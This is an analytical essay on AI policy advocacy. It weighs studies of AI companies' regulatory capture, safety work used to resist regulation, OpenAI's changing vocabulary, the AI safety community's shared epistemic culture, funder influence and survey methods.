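*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 ways companies might capture regulation and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the articles. In the 75 Reuters articles, the average rose from about two instances per article around the 2023 and 2024 AI summits to about three in early 2025.

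That rise fits a political climate in which companies had become bolder, but it could also reflect what Reuters chose to cover. The coding also required much judgement. Before discussing their differences, the two people who read each article had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles, and had none in common in 35. One of the 27 mechanisms, "ethics washing", means posing as a guardian of ethics or safety without taking meaningful action. A reader has to decide what counts as meaningful, which advocates and their critics often disagree about. Birhane and colleagues state that they were not measuring how much capture occurs.

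### Safety as an argument against regulation

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can use safety work to hold off regulation. They build on legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 argument that people can use software to reduce the burden the law places on them, as file-sharing services did with copyright. Companies may avoid an existing law or shape a future one, and Yew and Judge put open-source releases, safety evaluations and alignment techniques in the second group.

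Their best example concerns evaluations. Companies describe their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises, such as adding safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability. But they also call the science of testing "nascent" and conclude that governments should fund more research before writing strict laws. Anthropic told California's legislators in 2024 that this immaturity "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Together, the two claims favour self-regulation for as long as the science remains immature.

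Anthropic's record partly supports the suspicion that the argument was convenient, because in 2023 Dario Amodei had recommended mandatory tests despite the same weakness. But by 2024 the company had found its own safety policy hard to apply, and in 2026 it asked for stricter rules, roughly when it had said they might make sense. If Anthropic had only needed an excuse, it could have kept using the same argument.

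Yew and Judge describe how safety work can function, whatever its makers intend, and illustrate this with examples they selected. They do not argue that the techniques fail to protect people. Nor do they count how often safety work delays a law, or compare those cases with ones where it helped produce a law. In California, voluntary safety policies helped produce a law by giving legislators something to write into SB 53, but they may also have given legislators a reason to ask for no more.

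### Counting OpenAI's words

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied how OpenAI's language changed, using 424 articles from its website and 30 research publications dating from December 2015 to July 2025. They counted important words by year, used a computer to group related phrases, and read the passages that mentioned ethics. The table gives some of the website counts.

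| Word | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Governance | 1 | 0 | 33 | 18 | 5 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Only 16 of the 424 articles used "ethics" or a related word, and most of those used it once. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into the language of safety and alignment, which gave more weight to technical staff and less to affected communities and social scientists. They regard this as a form of ethics-washing.

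The counts show that safety dominates OpenAI's public language, but they are weaker evidence that the company abandoned ethics. The website articles did not mention ethics before 2019. The word then appeared about once for every 60 mentions of safety in 2019 and once for every 100 in 2024, a small change when the numbers are this low. The yearly totals are also not adjusted for how much OpenAI published. A count can also mix different senses of a word. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly in its reinforcement learning sense of the rule by which a system chooses its actions.

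Word counts are an even poorer guide to what a company wants from the law, because sentences for and against licensing can both contain the word "safety". OpenAI still used the word often in 2025, when Altman was arguing against prior approval. The fall in the use of "governance" after 2023 fits the change in position better, but a few long articles could account for it.

### When holding a position is costly

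Proof of self-interest would not show that an argument is false. Nvidia profits when people run open-weight models, but it may still be right that defenders need them. Self-interest matters most where outsiders have to take the speaker's word for something, such as a company's private test results.

Some advocates have also taken positions that predictably hurt them. MIRI expected secrecy about its research to make fundraising harder. Protesters from Stop AI risked arrest by blocking OpenAI's doors. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms after officials had threatened to label it a supply chain risk, so it knew the risk of refusing. A judge temporarily blocked the label on 26 March 2026, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, but the dispute was still in court that autumn.

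Taking a position that harms one's own interests is fairly good evidence of sincerity but little evidence of being right. Such a position can also bring benefits. Anthropic's refusal may have helped it recruit staff and win customers who distrust the Pentagon, though the company could hardly have counted on gaining more than it lost.

### How a community forms its views

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues studied how people come to share a view of AI risk. They examined the field's web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these hold together a single community with its own values and ways of deciding what is true. A typical member might read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a student group, follow the forums, and then take a job building language models.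 Members work in companies, universities and policy groups, so the community's ideas reach all three.

This helps to explain why many advocates might change their minds at about the same time. If they read the same forecasts and trust the same people, one essay can persuade hundreds of them. From outside, this would look much like hundreds of people independently weighing new evidence. But shared habits cannot explain which way the community's views shift, and they have not prevented deep disagreements. MIRI and Anthropic both came out of this community, and MIRI wants a ban on what Anthropic is building.

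A close community may also examine its evidence less strictly. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that when researchers worried about extinction built their own intellectual world outside the universities, they escaped academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for one of these strengths, independent checking, in ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. With only ten papers and one person coding them, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%. Even so, advocates who say new evidence changed their minds may often be relying on results nobody else has checked.

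Who counts as part of the community also affects what the community seems to believe. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* led to an argument about whether its sample had overlooked the people around MIRI and PauseAI. Suppose a survey reaches 80 people at research institutes, 8 of whom want AI development to stop. The next year it reaches the same 80 people and 20 campaigners who all want it to stop. Support for stopping rises from 10% to 28%, although nobody has changed their mind.

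### Do grantees follow their funders?

In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-making body tied to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for many projects that spread the community's ideas. The fund dissolved when FTX went bankrupt. Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong" afterwards, and in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute made a much more drastic public demand than any it had made before. Losing a rich patron evidently did not make advocates timid, but this is a weak test because other funders remained, above all Coefficient Giving.

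The Musk Foundation had been a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, and Musk signed the institute's 2023 letter. But in 2025 the institute called for a ban on superintelligence, which would also restrict Musk's company, xAI. The institute would have been unlikely to do this if it were simply following its donor.

These examples do not show whether money usually changes grantees' positions. Funders choose groups whose plans they like, so they would mostly agree with their grantees even if they had no influence on them. Similarly, Tran and colleagues note that a rule can match what an industry wanted without the industry having captured the regulator. To separate influence from selection, a researcher would need to know what each group wanted before its first grant and whether its position changed when its funder's did. No published study appears to have done this for AI safety.

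AI companies also fund safety work. Yew and Judge point out that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all contribute to the AI Safety Fund, which pays independent researchers to study how to evaluate frontier models. A researcher who depends on such grants has some reason to favour more evaluation over a ban, but may have applied for them because they already held that view.

### Asking the same people twice

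The most direct way to find out whether advocates have changed their minds would be to ask the same people the same questions every year. No published survey appears to have done this on openness or regulation. Pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans how worried they are about AI, but those questions don't measure views on policy, and most respondents are not advocates.

The surveys that do reach advocates tend to record their views at only one point in time. In *Polls on de-accelerating AI*, 39 users of an effective altruism forum chose between policies. About 60% wanted an immediate pause, a pause once AI reached some threshold, or no AGI ever, while 31% preferred some other regulation and 5% wanted to speed up. The pollster warned that such a small group might be very unrepresentative. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on longer interviews with people in the field, held between March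 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer gradually changed the questions, so even answers from the beginning and end of that year are hard to compare.

The 1,386 AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 would be a good group to follow, because their names and shared position are on record. A researcher could ask them each year what they wanted from the law and whether they still worked for the same company. If those who left the industry moved towards stricter rules and those who stayed did not, that would suggest that interest or company culture matters. If both groups moved together after an incident, evidence would be the better explanation.
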